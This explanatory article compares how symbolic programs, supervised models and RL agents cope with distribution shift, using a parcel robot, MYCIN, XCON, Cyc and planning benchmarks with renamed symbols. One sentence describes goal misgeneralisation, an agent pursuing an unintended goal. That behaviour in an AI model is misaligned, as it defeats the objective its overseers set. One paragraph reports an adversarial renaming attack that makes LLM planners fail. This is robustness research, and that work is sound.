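# How Symbolic AI, Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning Cope with Changed Conditions

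## Three ways to build a system, and the kinds of change it can meet

There are three established ways to give an AI system its behaviour. In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit rules and facts, which an inference procedure applies; such a system is a symbolic program. In supervised learning, people collect examples paired with the right answers and fit a model to them. In reinforcement learning (RL), people reward some results of the system's actions and train it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Symbolic methods dominated research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s and produced the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN. Learning with neural networks became dominant from about 2012, and many current systems mix the methods.

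Each method ties a system to assumptions about its surroundings. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used to build or train a system and those it meets in use. Situations within the range of the training data are called in-distribution, and those outside it are called out-of-distribution. Some systems perform slightly worse outside that range, while others lose most of their performance just beyond it, which engineers call brittleness.

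### One parcel robot, three designs

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse has to sort parcels into three bins: fragile goods, flat packets, and everything else. The parcels arrive one at a time on a conveyor belt, under a camera.

Engineers who build the robot as a symbolic program write its rules by hand. Under these rules, a parcel with a red sticker goes in the fragile bin, and a parcel with no sticker that is less than 3 centimetres thick goes with the flat packets. To lift a parcel, the robot lowers its suction cup onto the middle of the top face and starts the pump. People also supply the vocabulary (sticker, thickness, top face) and the measuring routines that turn camera readings into facts. The program makes inferences by matching the conditions of the rules against the facts about the current parcel. It adds each conclusion to the facts and repeats the process until it reaches an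 action. After deployment, the rules and the vocabulary stay fixed until a person edits them.

For the supervised version, people photograph many thousands of parcels and record the right bin for each photograph. They also choose a model, a function that turns a photograph into a probability for each bin. Training sets the model's many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Nobody specifies what a sticker is, so the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. The weights and the list of three bins stay fixed at deployment. The model returns only one answer per photograph, so an ordinary program moves the arm.

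Training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct bin, f(xᵢ; θ) the model's output and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The aim is to minimize the average loss over the n training examples. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct bin. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

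For the RL version, people supply a place to practise and a reward, such as one point for each parcel in the correct bin, instead of rules or labelled photographs. Awarding the point requires knowing which bin is correct, which is easy in a simulator because the simulator generated the parcel. The machine computes a policy, a mapping from what the robot observes to what it does. Here the policy directly controls where the arm grips, how fast it swings and when it lets go. The policy's weights are usually fixed at deployment. The points often stop then too, because nobody checks every bin in a working warehouse.

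The policy π that training looks for makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. With γ at 0.9, a point is worth 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten, so the robot gains by working quickly. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the undiscounted sum of rewards may not exist for a task without a fixed end, so researchers either discount the rewards or cut the task off after a set number of steps.

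*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) explains why someone might choose trial and error over examples. A supervised system typically returns a single action for an input, such as the word "giraffe" for a picture of one, whereas the hardest problems call for a long sequence of actions. Engineers can fit a policy to recordings of an expert at work, which is called imitation learning. But the recordings would have to cover a very wide range of decisions, and it is notoriously hard to work out which decision in a long sequence led to a good result. RL doesn't need such recordings, but on hard problems its agents typically need billions of interactions, which in most cases only a simulator can provide. Jeen argues that for most real problems a perfect simulator is too expensive to build. An RL parcel robot may therefore face a distribution shift on its first day at work, even if nothing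 in the warehouse has changed.

The first formula averages over the training photographs and the second over whatever happens in the practice environment, so neither includes the warehouse where the robot will work. Researchers measure the resulting drop in performance with the generalisation gap, which for a predictor is its average loss on test data minus its average loss on training data, and for an agent is its reward in training minus its reward in testing. Kirk and colleagues advise against using the gap alone, since a robot that chooses bins at random has a gap of about zero. Under the reward formula, an agent can also earn full points in training while pursuing a goal that differs from the rewarded one elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

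### What can change

Researchers sort the changes that a predictor can meet by asking which part of the data moves. Write p(x, y) for the probability of meeting photograph x together with right answer y. This splits in two ways: into p(x) · p(y|x), the frequency of the photograph times the probability of the answer given the photograph, or into p(y) · p(x|y), the frequency of the answer times the probability of the photograph given the answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the standard definitions:

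- In covariate shift, the inputs change: p(x) moves and p(y|x) stays.
- In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes: p(y) moves and p(x|y) stays.
- In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes: p(y|x) moves.

More can change for an agent, because its actions affect what it meets next. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a single step of interaction, in which the agent receives an observation of the world's state and acts, the state changes, and a reward follows. A change can affect the observations (the same state looks different), the effects of actions (the same action in the same state leads somewhere else) or the reward (the same outcome earns a different score). The paper also includes changes to the situation in which the agent starts and to the machinery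 that runs the policy, for instance when engineers round off the policy's weights to fit a cheaper chip.

Hand-written rules have no training distribution, so it is more useful to ask how they can stop fitting the world. The world may contain a new kind of object that the vocabulary does not cover. A precondition that nobody wrote down, because it always held, may fail. Or the requirement may change, so that a rule which still describes the world correctly gives the wrong instruction. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a planner that revises its own symbolic description of the world. The paper separately reports how often the description lacked a concept that the task needed and how often a recorded fact was incorrect.

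| System | Kind of change | On the parcel robot | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | New kind of object | Long cardboard tubes arrive, and no rule mentions tubes | The other parcels |
| Symbolic program | Unstated precondition fails | Parcels arrive wet; the lifting rule took a dry surface for granted | The kinds of parcel and their bins |
| Symbolic program | Changed requirement | Goods with lithium batteries now need a bin of their own | The parcels |
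| Predictor | Covariate shift | A large customer switches from brown boxes to white ones | The right bin for any given photograph |
| Predictor | Label shift | Fragile goods rise from 10 to 30 per cent of parcels before Christmas | The look of fragile parcels, and of the others |
| Predictor | Concept shift | The limit for flat packets rises from 3 to 5 centimetres | The mix of photographs |
| Agent | Change in observations | Someone knocks the camera out of line | The parcels, the arm and the points |
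| Agent | Change in the effects of actions | The pump wears out, and the same grip holds less weight | The camera image and the points |
| Agent | Change in the reward | A correct bin earns a point only within five seconds | The parcels, the camera and the arm |

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, but the Christmas rush shows the difference. Suppose half of all fragile parcels land with the sticker face down and look like any other box in the photograph. In ordinary months, 5 parcels in 100 are fragile with a hidden sticker and 90 are not fragile, so a parcel without a visible sticker is fragile with probability 5/95, or about 5 per cent. Before Christmas the figures are 15 and 70, and the probability rises to 15/85, or about 18 per cent. Fragile parcels look the same as before, but the same photograph now implies a different probability that the parcel is fragile, which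 pure covariate shift rules out. If every sticker were visible, the photograph would determine the correct bin and this probability would not change. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold when the input fully determines the label.

Engineers need to identify the kind of shift because it determines what they can still rely on. Label shift suits problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes show that if p(x|y) has not changed, old examples remain usable when each is weighted by the new frequency of its label divided by the old one. For the Christmas rush, that means a weight of 3 for every fragile parcel and about 0.78 for every other, which turns the old 5 per cent into the new 18. No such simple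 correction works for concept shift, where the old labels themselves may be wrong. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) places concept shift in domains whose classes depend on a frame of reference. "Flat" is such a class, because its meaning depends on the warehouse's current limit.

Real changes are seldom of only one kind. A new customer may bring white boxes and more glassware in the same week. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are probably the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with. It adds that critics consider either one alone insufficient for common tasks. Tasche studies a broader class of shifts that arises when one of the two follows the other.

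A learning agent also changes its own data, which can be mistaken for a shift. As a parcel robot improves, it drops fewer boxes, so its recordings from June will not match those from May. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift, because the mechanism that produces the data has not changed. They also do not count obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, although every observation differs from the last, but they would count a new rule of movement. Conversely, the mechanism can change while the observations look the same. In one of their examples, an agent starts on the left side with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70 per cent of the time, so it cannot detect the two changes from its observations alone until it moves.

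An agent that withstands one kind of change may fail under another, so anyone who calls an agent "robust" needs to name the change. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues compare, a simulated running robot scored 5,751 under its training conditions. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901. Noise of the same numerical size on its actions cut it only to 3,790, though the two disturbances may not be equally severe. The available benchmarks also test some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the agent's starting state and 29 vary the observations, while 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the effects of actions. They explain that rearranging or repainting a simulated scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

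### Coping at once and adapting afterwards

When a warehouse changes, how well a robot sorts the first unfamiliar parcel is a separate question from how well it sorts once it or its makers have had time to respond. Zero-shot generalisation is good performance in a new situation without any practice in it. Kirk and colleagues define a strict test of this, in which an agent trains on one set of environments and is evaluated on another, with no earlier training in the test environments or access to data from them. In Procgen, a set of computer-generated video games, an agent practises on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays levels drawn from the game's full range.

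Adaptation is whatever improves performance after the change, and it takes a different form in each design. Someone edits the symbolic program's rules. The supervised model is trained further on newly labelled photographs. The RL robot keeps practising, as long as it still receives rewards. A change in the reward is a special case, because a policy with fixed weights that receives no reward cannot detect the change. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary, the policy often needs an input that indicates the current goal.

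The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some policies have a memory, so after three dropped parcels the robot may grip harder although none of its weights has changed. Kirk and colleagues allow such policies in the zero-shot test if they adjust within a single episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Wibowo and colleagues call the same behaviour adaptation because it draws on experience from after the change. It is safest to report performance immediately after the change separately from later performance, as their evaluation method does. They also distinguish changes between training and use from changes that occur while the agent is running. A robot can face both, for example if it moves from the simulator to the warehouse in March and its pump wears out in July.

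Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for caring about zero-shot performance even when a robot will keep learning. First, the robot must perform reasonably well from the start to be safe to switch on. Second, where a model needs an expensive safety audit, every update to its weights may require another. They add that good initial performance and good later learning may conflict, so the choice between them depends on the task.

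### Systems that combine the methods

Working systems rarely use only one method. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes Amazon's Robin robots, which pick packages from cluttered piles on a conveyor belt and handle up to 6 million packages a day. A neural network first marks out each package in the camera image. A hand-designed procedure then fits the largest possible ellipse inside each visible face and looks up ready-made placements for the arm's eight suction cups. The engineers originally wrote rules of thumb for which package to take first: the biggest, the highest, or the least covered by others. Each rule had exceptions. The biggest package may lie under small ones, and the highest may be tall and unstable. The engineers replaced these rules with a model that uses past picks to predict how likely a new pick is to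 succeed. In a trial with more than a million picks per method, the learned ordering had a success rate of 93.73 per cent, compared with 92.28 per cent for the best hand-written ordering tested. The engineers kept the hand-designed procedure for placing the cups.

A later version also used learning for the placement. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, took 1,000 real picks, shifted each at random many times, and used the existing success model, which had been trained on labelled examples, to score every shift as better or worse. They then trained further models on about 28,000 such comparisons to correct proposed picks. Missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent over a million picks in each group, but the robot gripped two packages at once slightly more often, in 0.89 per cent of picks instead of 0.84.

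Large language models use the same device on a larger scale. Their first and longest stage of training is text prediction. The model receives a passage and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This has the same form as the first objective above, and the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower task. Yang and colleagues describe the usual sequence for training on human feedback. The developers first fit the model to high-quality answers that people have provided. They then train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they apply RL, using the reward model's scores in place of the points for correct bins.

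A model made in this way can meet any shift that a predictor or an agent can. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model whose training ended before 2023 and is asked to name Lionel Messi's football club. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. This is concept shift, because the right answer to the same question has changed. The model's makers can fine-tune it on newer text, or they can leave its weights unchanged and have a search program insert a current article before the question.

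## How hand-written rules fail, and what repairing them costs

The best-documented symbolic programs are expert systems, which reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Many were production systems, which store if-then rules in a rule memory and facts about the current case in a working memory. An interpreter applies the rules to the facts.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) described a production system that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer. DEC let customers assemble a VAX-11/780 computer from a list of 420 components, and a typical order contained about 90 of them. Many orders lacked a part that the machine needed to run. The program, which DEC called XCON, added the missing parts and drew diagrams that showed technicians where everything went.

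### One cycle of a production system

The interpreter repeats the same cycle as the parcel robot's program, with a step for choosing among rules:

1. Match: it lists the rules whose conditions all hold.
2. Choose: if several rules qualify, it picks one.
3. Act: it carries out the actions of that rule, which add facts to working memory or change facts already there.
4. Repeat: it starts again with the changed facts, and stops when no rule qualifies.

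One XCON rule concerned a multiplexer, a circuit board that connects terminals to the computer. The rule applied if the current subtask was to place boards in a box, the next board was a multiplexer with no panel space yet, a suitable rack had enough free slots, and a few similar conditions held. It then switched the subtask to checking the panel space. This changed working memory, so the rules about panel space could apply on the next cycle.

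For the second step, XCON relied heavily on a preference for special cases, as *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches, plus some others, the interpreter picks the more specific rule. On the parcel robot, a rule for parcels with a red sticker and a battery label would override the rule for all parcels with a red sticker. An author can therefore add an exception without changing the general rule. But suppose there is also a rule for parcels with a red sticker that are less than 3 centimetres thick. A thin parcel with a red sticker and a battery label matches both special rules, and neither is more specific than the other. The interpreter then has to break the tie in some other way, which the people who wrote the rules may not have had in mind.

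An average order took XCON 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computing time. The program seldom had to undo a step, because at almost every point its rules were enough to pick a correct next move. McDermott had expected to need further rules to test whether each subtask had reached its goal, but he didn't need them, because a subtask was finished when none of its rules applied any longer. This holds only if the rules are complete. If a new component needs a step that no rule covers, the rules also stop applying, and the program moves on as if the subtask were finished.

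### Two failures of MYCIN

MYCIN, a production system that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, shows the effects of incomplete rules in practice. It asked a physician about the patient's age, symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, then recommended antibiotics. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) reports that MYCIN, when physicians used it as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. It never went into routine use. McCarthy called programs of this sort brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations.

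MYCIN could not handle Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was complete. A physician who entered a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". McCarthy explains MYCIN's limits through its ontology, the set of things that the variables in its rules can stand for. This set contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. A bacterium missing from the set cannot match the condition of any rule, so the program cannot reason about it.

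In the second example, a physician entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN's vocabulary was sufficient for this case, its rules matched, and its cycle finished normally.

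In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy notes that MYCIN's rules went straight from information about the patient to a treatment, with no prediction of what the treatment would do. The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. Its ontology did not include illness or death, and adding them would have been difficult. The danger of cholera comes from two processes running at the same time: the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid. McCarthy knew of no formalism that could conveniently express common-sense knowledge about such concurrent events.

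"Unrecognized response" stops the consultation, and the maintainers can see which entry to add. The cholera recommendation is harder to notice because it looks exactly like a correct one, so catching it takes someone who knows medicine.

Experts disagreed about how serious this was. Some told McCarthy that MYCIN would be fit for sale if someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy pointed out that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that it was not clear whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, since the physician was supposed to supply it. That defence depends on the user's knowledge, so it would not help a program that acts without supervision.

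### Why nobody can finish the rules

The obvious remedy, writing the missing rules, has no natural end. McCarthy gave the classic explanation in 1980, using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However long the list becomes, a reader can always think of another requirement. Nobody can list every precondition a real action needs to have its intended effect, which is known as the qualification problem. The suction cup's failure on wet parcels is an example.

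A longer list of preconditions also gives the program more to check. If the rule for crossing a river requires unbroken oars, the program has to confirm this before it can use the rule. With a hundred such conditions, it would spend its time checking them and might never cross. So whoever writes the rule has to leave out most preconditions, including some that will one day fail.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of specifying what an action does not change. When the parcel robot moves a box, the box's position changes, but its weight, the positions of other boxes and the speed of the belt stay the same. People take this for granted, but a logical inference procedure can use only what follows from its statements. A robot with 20 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fact would need up to 20 × 50 = 1,000 statements to cover every combination,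 nearly all of them to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

Planning programs get round this with a convention, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, set out using Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot arm restacks blocks on a table. The rule for putting down a block, written ?ob, has three parts:

- Precondition: the arm is holding ?ob.
- Facts that become true: ?ob is on the table, ?ob is clear (nothing is on top of it), and the arm is empty.
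- Facts that become false: the arm is holding ?ob.

Everything the rule does not list stays as it was. This removes the thousand statements, but it works only if the author has listed every effect and only the listed actions change the world. Both conditions hold in Blocksworld by definition. The second can fail in a warehouse, where a worker may take a parcel off the belt while the robot is planning.

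### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Another approach is to let a program draw tentative conclusions and withdraw them later. Ordinary logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding an assumption can never remove a conclusion. McCarthy contrasts this with everyday reasoning in *Common Sense Reasoning*, also from the 1984 lecture. If you know that he has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride. If you learn that the car is at the garage, you drop the idea, although nothing you believed before was false. If you then hear that the car will be ready in half an hour, you change your mind again.

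From the late 1970s, researchers built formal systems for such default reasoning. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that a property holds for as few things as the known statements allow. A database might state that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal. The program then concludes that a sparrow flies, because no statement implies that sparrows are abnormal. Somebody can later add that ostriches are abnormal without changing the old statements. Exceptions to exceptions can be added the same way, which makes the database easier to maintain.

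The method also seemed a natural answer to the frame problem, because one default, that facts persist unless an action is abnormal with respect to them, could replace the thousand statements. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built XCON) showed that it gave the wrong result in a simple story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. A man called Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, and waiting has no stated effect. Everybody concludes that Fred dies.

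An abnormality is a fact that fails to persist. In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred, so the only abnormality is that Fred does not stay alive. In a second history, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, so the only abnormality is that the gun does not stay loaded. Each history contains an abnormality that the other lacks, so neither has a smaller set, and circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first. It implies only that either Fred is dead or the gun came unloaded.

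Researchers soon proposed repairs. One was to prefer histories in which changes happen as late as possible. This kills Fred, as it should, but it goes wrong when the task is to explain the past. If a car was in the car park in the morning and has gone by the evening, the same preference implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. A more durable solution, due to Raymond Reiter, gives each fact a complete list of its causes:

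the gun is loaded after a step ⇔ the step was loading it, or (it was loaded before, and the step was neither firing nor unloading it)

Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. This resolves the puzzle because the author has guaranteed that the list contains everything that can load or unload a gun. Nobody could guarantee a complete list for the rowboat. Default reasoning makes incomplete rules much easier to extend, but a program using it cannot detect that a default has stopped being true unless it is given a statement about the exception.

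### What a rule with variables does well

The rule for putting down a block mentions no particular block, so it applies to new blocks as well as the ones its author had in mind. A learned model has to acquire this generality from examples and may not. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) defines the property precisely. Suppose that renaming the objects one for one turns one planning problem into another. Then an action is possible in a state of the first problem exactly when its renamed version is possible in the matching state of the second, and the resulting states also match. Swapping the names therefore turns a plan for one problem into a plan for the other.

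A classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, is also unaffected by the names of the actions and relations, as long as they are changed consistently. Researchers use this to test whether a language model is working through a problem or relying on familiar words. PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues released in 2022, contains ordinary Blocksworld problems and versions that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. In the version with misleading words, known as Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block might become "attack". Apart from the names, the solutions are the same as before.

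Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a planner and language models on 600 problems of three to five blocks in both versions. The planner, Fast Downward, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the originals, but no ordinary model reached 5 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the strange names into the usual ones raised its score only to 10 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the originals and 52.8 per cent of the mystery versions.

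Later models have greatly narrowed the gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planners on 360 new problems in eight domains. The problems are much harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks instead of at most five. The planners had 30 minutes per problem, and a separate program checked every language model's plans. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. Replacing all the names with random strings could not change the planner's result, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152.

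Recognizing the disguised domains does not explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its reasoning text shows that it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for instance by recognizing a grid with pushable objects as the puzzle game Sokoban. It may have seen many such problems in training. But in the four domains it never identified, it failed only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved before they were disguised, about the same proportion as in the domains it did identify.

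Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names most likely to make a plan fail instead of choosing arbitrary ones. They used RL to train a small language model to propose new names, rewarding it when a larger model's plan failed. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. In a simple task, fetching a key and opening a door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with the ordinary names, 73 per cent with random words and 14 per cent with the small model's names.

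| Source | New names | System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Misleading words | Fast Downward (planner) | 100% | 100% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| | | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Random strings | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 0% |
| | | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 25.8% |
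| | | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Obadinma and Zhu (Blocksworld) | Random words | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% |
| | | o4-mini | 92% | 44% |

The three sets of problems differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row, or between rows from the same source, mean much.

The effect of renaming on a language model depends on the kind of name used and on how many names change. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead after the game's terms had been renamed. Ordinary dictionary words lowered their performance most and random strings least, probably because a real word has a meaning that conflicts with the rules of the game. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more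 of the relations in Blocksworld, and the share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The model never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the strange names into sensible ones, it recovered most of the meanings and then planned well from its own translation. The model could interpret the names and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. A separate translation step may therefore help, and so may a planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a method that has language models put the task into the formal language PDDL raised GPT-5-mini's average on four PlanBench sets from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without it.

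None of this makes the planner more robust in general. Rules with variables are bound to survive only changes that, like renaming, leave the structure of a problem untouched. A lifting rule that works only on dry cardboard will fail on every wet parcel, whatever anyone calls the parcels. A planner that ignores names also gets no help from informative ones. Learned planners can be indifferent to names too. *GADAR* (2026) presents one that converts each problem into a graph without names before the neural network receives it, and an automatic test checks that a renamed problem yields an identical graph. The protection comes from the representation, so people can build it into a learned system if they know in advance which changes should make no difference.

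### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Repairing a rule is simple in principle. During XCON's development, experts checked its configurations for mistakes. When they found one, McDermott located the rule responsible, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed the rule or split it into two, for situations the old one had treated alike. In a formal test in late 1979, six experts checked 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 errors. McDermott corrected the rules responsible, and XCON then configured the affected orders correctly. A developer who finds a mistake in a neural network usually cannot identify the part that caused it. The equivalent repair is further training, which adjusts many weights at once.

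The difficulty was the number of repairs. The April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and he was surprised to find that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC also needed a database with eight to ten facts about each component. No single source in the company had them all, and compiling them took about three person-months.

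DEC then had to maintain the program. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's maintenance group were mostly engineers with no background in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott had written the rules in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from McDermott's university before they could take over. DEC later trained such staff with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By the time of Polit's article, XCON had grown to 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 that DEC made in the United States.

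By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The task was the same as in 1980, but DEC's catalogue kept changing, and every new disk drive or cabinet could bring its own constraints. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change.

The design of a production system helps to explain why. Each rule is written separately, which is meant to make adding one easy, but rules interact through working memory and through the step in which the interpreter chooses among them. If a new rule has all the conditions of an old rule plus one more, it will silently take over some of the old rule's cases. Among 250 rules there are about 31,000 pairs that could interact in this way, and among 6,200 there are about 19 million. XCON's rules were grouped by subtask, which ruled out most of these pairs.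 But the grouping created another dependence, because it allowed each rule to rely on the results of earlier subtasks.

DEC began rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. In the original program, the order in which rules ran depended on details of their conditions, such as which of two rules was more specific. Anyone who wanted to change the order had to know about these effects, which were not written down anywhere. RIME made them explicit by requiring engineers to assign each rule to a kind of problem and a stage of work on it, such as proposing possible next steps, eliminating unsuitable ones or carrying out the chosen one. A maintainer could then see what a rule was for and where a new one belonged. In 1987 the rewrite was still under way, so DEC could judge only its potential to make maintenance easier. RIME also did not slow the catalogue changes that made the maintenance necessary.

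### Cyc, and the case for rules that people can inspect

XCON's knowledge covered one company's products. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge whose absence made expert systems brittle. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. After about a hundred person-years the knowledge base held around a million such statements.

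Cyc's engineers ran into the problems of default reasoning on a large scale. The statement about hearts, for example, is false during heart surgery. So they treated nearly every assertion as true by default and attached it to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light to see by. At first they also gave each assertion a number for its certainty. Lenat reports that builders of expert systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place just to make one rule override another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's engineers replaced most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another, and had the program weigh the arguments for and against a conclusion.

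Using variables in rules saved Cyc's engineers a lot of writing. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc can work out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. The engineers would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they imported the biological classification of species and added one rule, with variables standing for any two groups: if neither group is part of the other, assume that they have no members in common.

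Even so, the knowledge base grew to about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years to build. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about eight minutes of labour per assertion, including the programmers' work, compared with twelve in 1995. Each assertion took little work, but nobody knew how many would be enough.

In *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, the essayist Yuxi Liu concludes that it failed. Liu writes that after 40 years and 200 million dollars Cyc had not reached intellectual maturity, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, left outsiders with no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc never produced results on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses relied on standard techniques that other companies also sold. According to a passage from the essay that appears in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the original plan was to give Cyc enough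 hand-written knowledge that it could then learn by reading and running its own experiments.

Lenat's own publications support Liu on this point. In 1995 Lenat wrote that a million hand-written axioms would be enough for machine learning and language understanding to take over the work from the mid-1990s. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described a knowledge base tens of times larger that people had still written by hand. Software tools had made the work faster, but machine learning and language understanding had not taken it over.

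Cyc's engineers also had to build its reasoning methods by hand. A general theorem prover can in principle draw every conclusion that follows from a set of statements, but Cyc's was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the engineers eventually switched it off. By 2023 Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialized reasoning modules, including one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the engineers asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another module. Moving Cyc to a new field could therefore require new code as well as new facts.

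Lenat and Marcus defend the approach for a different reason. Cyc can supply the complete chain of reasoning for every argument it produces, including the origin of each fact and rule. They consider this essential wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their examples of ChatGPT's blunders come from 2023 models, but the argument also applies to more accurate systems, because people still don't know when those systems are wrong. They want hybrids in which a logical system and a language model check each other's conclusions, rather than a return to rules alone. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists.

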